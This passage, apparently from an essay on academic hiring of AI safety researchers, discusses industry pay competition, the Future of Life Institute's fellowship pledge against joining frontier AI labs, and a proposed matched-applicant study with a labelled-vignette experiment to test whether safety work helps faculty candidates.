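Daniel Larremore, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder who studies academic labour markets, told Undark (2025) that the machine learning boom had created a lot of demand from industry. He meant this as a hopeful point about doctoral graduates in general, for whom jobs outside universities can be easier to find than faculty posts. The same demand is a problem for departments trying to hire safety researchers. Declined job offers were already the most common reason computing departments gave for unfilled positions.

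The Future of Life Institute has tried to discourage its fellows from joining certain AI companies. It asks them to agree that it is a "net negative for humanity" to join a company that is racing to build artificial general intelligence and isn't pushing for strong binding regulation. A fellow who joins one within two years of finishing the fellowship must give half of their gross pay, including shares and bonuses, to a charity that both sides accept. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and the rule applies even to jobs on their safety teams.

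The pledge removes the financial advantage of a company job only if the company pays less than twice as much as the university. Suppose a university offers $150,000 and a company offers $450,000 (both figures are invented). After giving away half, the fellow would still have $225,000 before tax, 50% more than the professor. But a two-year postdoc would last longer than the period the pledge covers, so the pledge gives fellows a reason to stay in academia at first, while they build a record for the faculty market.

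Many safety researchers would dispute the institute's judgement, since companies decide how to train and release the most capable models and somebody has to make that process safer. The pledge also makes the institute's fellows unrepresentative of safety researchers in general, because people who expect to work at OpenAI probably don't apply. The institute is taking no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme, so no new fellows will join for a while.

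Access to models and computing power may matter more than pay in some kinds of safety research. Researchers who want to study how a company's newest model changes during training must work there or get its permission, while those who prove theorems about robustness or examine models that anyone can download can work at a university. If so, companies attract a disproportionate share of the people who work most directly on the safety of the most advanced systems, and the remaining academic candidates look more like conventional machine learning researchers. Departments could then hire few alignment specialists even if they wanted more.

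### Does safety work help a candidate?

Safety research may be an advantage for candidates, because the subject gets a lot of attention, students want courses in it, and a candidate may bring outside money. Jin had support from two funders as a student, and both she and Krueger won government-backed chairs, which a dean might well notice. But these are success stories, and there would be some whether safety candidates did better or worse than others. For example, if a department has 10 safety applicants and 200 others, and each applicant has a one in 20 chance of an interview, at least one safety applicant will be interviewed about 40% of the time.

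A candidate's research topic may instead make no difference when publications are equally good. This fits the fellows reasonably well, because their awards and universities would make them strong applicants in any area. A committee in an open search would probably also say it judges candidates this way. But alignment researchers sometimes publish in online forums or company reports, which committees may value less than conference papers, so a safety candidate could lose out even if nobody on the committee objects to safety research.

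The remaining explanation is that candidates succeed because their safety work also belongs to an established field. The advertisements suggest this, since more of them fit a conventional security researcher than an alignment researcher. So do Jin's publications and the 15 fellows who described their work as robustness, interpretability or fairness. There is little sign that candidates hide an interest in safety, and Krueger's career suggests that they don't need to.

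On present evidence, the established-field explanation looks the most likely. It would also explain why these professors' titles don't include the word "safety". However, it could be true alongside either of the others. For example, a candidate might be shortlisted for her work on robustness, and her interest in safety might then win her the job over another robustness researcher.

### A comparison that would settle it

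Departments' hiring files contain the decisive evidence because they include applicants who weren't hired. A group of departments could give researchers several years of applications with the names removed. Two readers who didn't know the outcomes would classify each applicant's papers as safety, a neighbouring field or something else. The researchers would then match safety applicants with others who had similar publications, universities and years since the doctorate, and compare how many in each group got interviews and offers.

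One department's files wouldn't be enough to show whether departments favor applicants who work on safety. Michigan interviewed about 6.4% of its faculty applicants in 2023–24. If 20 of them had worked on safety and the topic made no difference, the department would interview one or two of the 20 on average. But it would interview three or more about 13% of the time by luck alone, which could easily look like a strong preference for safety. Thirty interviews from 200 safety applications across ten such departments would be much stronger evidence, although many of the applications would come from the same people.

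Matching can't show what would have happened if a candidate had described her work differently. Researchers could test this with a fictional application based on the four papers about planted triggers described earlier. They would randomly assign professors to see the same papers presented as either alignment or AI security, then ask each professor whether to interview the candidate.

| If this explanation is right | Matched applicants | The same papers under two labels |
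|---|---|---|
| Safety work is an advantage | Safety applicants get more interviews | Professors prefer the alignment version |
| The topic makes no difference | Both groups get about as many | Professors rate both versions alike |
| An established field is the way in | Safety applicants with papers in established fields do better than those without | Professors prefer the security version |

Professors may be more generous to a fictional candidate than to a real one who would take a scarce position, so the experiment works best as a supplement to the files. Interviews with candidates and committee members would help explain the results but couldn't replace the comparison, because rejected candidates rarely learn the reason and committee members are unlikely to remember the hundreds of applicants who never came to campus.

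The study should also record who turned down offers and where they went. If safety candidates receive as many offers as their peers but accept fewer, departments already want to hire them but are losing them to companies. More designated positions would help little unless they came with better pay, more computing power or access to the models the candidates want to study.
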